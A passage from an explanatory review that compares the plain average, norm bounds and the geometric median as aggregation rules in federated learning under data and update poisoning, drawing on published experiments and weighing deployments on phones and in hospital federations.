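Most of these experiments corrupt between a fifth and two fifths of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so corrupting a quarter would mean corrupting 250 million phones. The researchers put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for attackers who only poison data, and at 0.01% for attackers who control the updates.

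Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. At an estimated $25 per device, the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords, and an insider who could corrupt a tenth of all phones would probably control the server too.

At these fractions, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even the plain average stayed fairly accurate. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% under data poisoning and to 82.9% under update poisoning. On a set of shopping records, update poisoning lowered its accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. This second loss is significant by their standard, since they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service.

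The way they measure damage also makes the average look better than it is, because they report the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. Their attackers magnify updates without limit against the average, and they note that a single corrupted client then stops all further learning. The 82.9% is therefore the accuracy of the best model from any round. A server could keep that model only if it had saved it and detected the later damage.

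Sampling fewer phones per round delays this damage. If 0.01% of phones are corrupted, at least one appears in about one round in 200 when the server draws 50 phones per round, and in 39% of rounds when it draws 5,000. The average needs some protection in either case, but not necessarily a geometric median. With a norm bound, attacks with a realistic fraction of corrupted clients lowered accuracy by at most one point. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did equally well. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients corrupted, accuracy fell by less than five points with the norm bound and did not fall with the other two rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not attack RFA.

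The argument that attackers control only a small fraction of clients does not apply to hospitals, because one corrupted member of a 20-hospital federation is 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make a lasting takeover unlikely in such federations. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective there, even against the plain average.

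### Why can the average win when attackers only change labels?

An attacker who mislabels training examples but otherwise follows the procedure cannot send an arbitrary vector. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that this restriction can make the plain average the better choice.

Let h be the honest average gradient and p the average gradient of the corrupted clients, who make up a fraction δ of the total. The plain average is

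(1 − δ)h + δp = h + δ(p − h).

If every corrupted gradient is within A of h, the error is at most δA. An attacker who can send any gradient can make A arbitrarily large, but changing only labels limits how large A can get. For example, in softmax regression, a simple classifier that assigns a probability to each class, the gradient for one example is at most twice as long as the example's input vector, whatever the label.

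A robust rule's error depends instead on how much the honest clients differ. If ξ is the largest distance from an honest gradient to h, the rule can guarantee an error of at most ρξ for some factor ρ. Peng and colleagues prove that for δ up to one third, no rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ), which is 0.125 when one client in ten is corrupted. In that case, the cone bound limits the geometric median's error to 1.01ξ, compared with 0.1A for the average. The average therefore has the better guarantee unless A is more than about ten times ξ, though the geometric median's actual error may be well below its bound.

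When clients have similar data, ξ is small and a robust rule can easily beat the average. When each client holds a single class, honest gradients differ from h about as much as mislabelled ones do, so A and ξ are similar in size. Over a training run, the average's remaining squared gradient is then of order δ²ξ², and no rule that treats all clients alike can improve on that order.

Peng and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of which flipped all its labels. When each client held one class of MNIST or CIFAR-10, the plain average was the most accurate rule, ahead of the trimmed mean, centred clipping and two filters. When the data was split randomly, the average was clearly the worst in one test and about as good as most rules in the others. In a further MNIST test that varied how unevenly the data was split, the average led consistently only when the split was extremely uneven. The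 one-class split is also a special case because the corrupted client has the only examples of its class, so a rule that excluded that client would leave the model with no examples of that class.

These tests did not include the geometric median, but Li and colleagues tested it. With flipped labels and uneven data, the plain average beat the geometric median in all four comparisons, by 79% to 58% in the closest one. The geometric median scored about the same in that setting without an attack, so most of the gap came from the rule itself rather than the attack.

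The plain average loses its advantage if attackers can do more than change labels. In experiments by García-Márquez and colleagues, attackers also magnified the updates they computed from flipped labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97% to 10% with the plain average, but stayed above 80% with Krum and Bulyan. An attacker who can change the inputs as well as the labels may also be able to increase A. Peng and colleagues point out that the result does not contradict earlier proofs that robust rules are optimal against poisoned data, because those proofs allow corrupted clients to cause unbounded disturbances.

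### What do deployed systems use?

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that federated applications used only the plain average in practice. Their examples were Google's keyboard, Apple's speech recognition for Siri, and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank. All fourteen platforms and simulators that Chen, Zhao and colleagues listed in 2026 still offered the average.

Robust rules are available in research software such as FLEXible, an open-source framework. García-Márquez and colleagues used it with an add-on library that simulates attacks and provides basic aggregation rules. The name "GeoMed" does not always mean the geometric median, so it helps to check the formula behind a rule's name. All the comparisons described here are simulations, so they do not show how a geometric median performs in a live service.

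Computing time is a weaker objection to the geometric median than it may seem. Each pass of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which approximates the median, takes time proportional to the number of clients, although Shejwalkar and colleagues list the computing time of RFA, a geometric-median method, as growing with the square of that number.

### Which conditions favour which rule?

The geometric median has its clearest advantage over a plain average when the honest clients have similar data but a sizeable minority of clients may send very large or random updates. Such updates, which can come from broken sensors, software bugs or crude attacks, make a plain average unsafe unless their norms are bounded.

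The geometric median may do worse than the average if attackers can coordinate small shifts in their updates. Larger training batches reduce the noise in honest clients' updates that makes such shifts hard to detect, and client momentum has a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that every rule, including the average, withstood this attack better as the batches grew.

For a service with millions of phones, an average with a norm bound is preferable to a geometric median if fewer than 0.1% of the phones are corrupted. The bound reduces accuracy only a little, and a corrupted phone in a round of thousands can move the model only slightly. A geometric median becomes more attractive if the operator cannot keep fake clients out, but rounds must be large enough to make a corrupted majority very unlikely.

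The choice is harder for a federation of hospitals. Each hospital has a large share of the influence, which favours a rule that limits how far any one update can move the result, but their patients may differ so much that the geometric median gives some hospitals' updates very little weight. If contracts and audits make arbitrary updates unlikely and mislabelled records are the main concern, the average is the better starting point. The hospitals can also train once with each rule and compare accuracy at each hospital, including on rare diagnoses, before they decide whether the protection is worth any loss of accuracy.

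The plain average is also easier to use with secure aggregation, because RFA needs extra secure sums and relies on clients to compute their own weights honestly. RFA is therefore better suited to faulty devices and poisoned data than to attackers who control the client software. Enforcing a norm bound also requires a check, but only one per client in each round.
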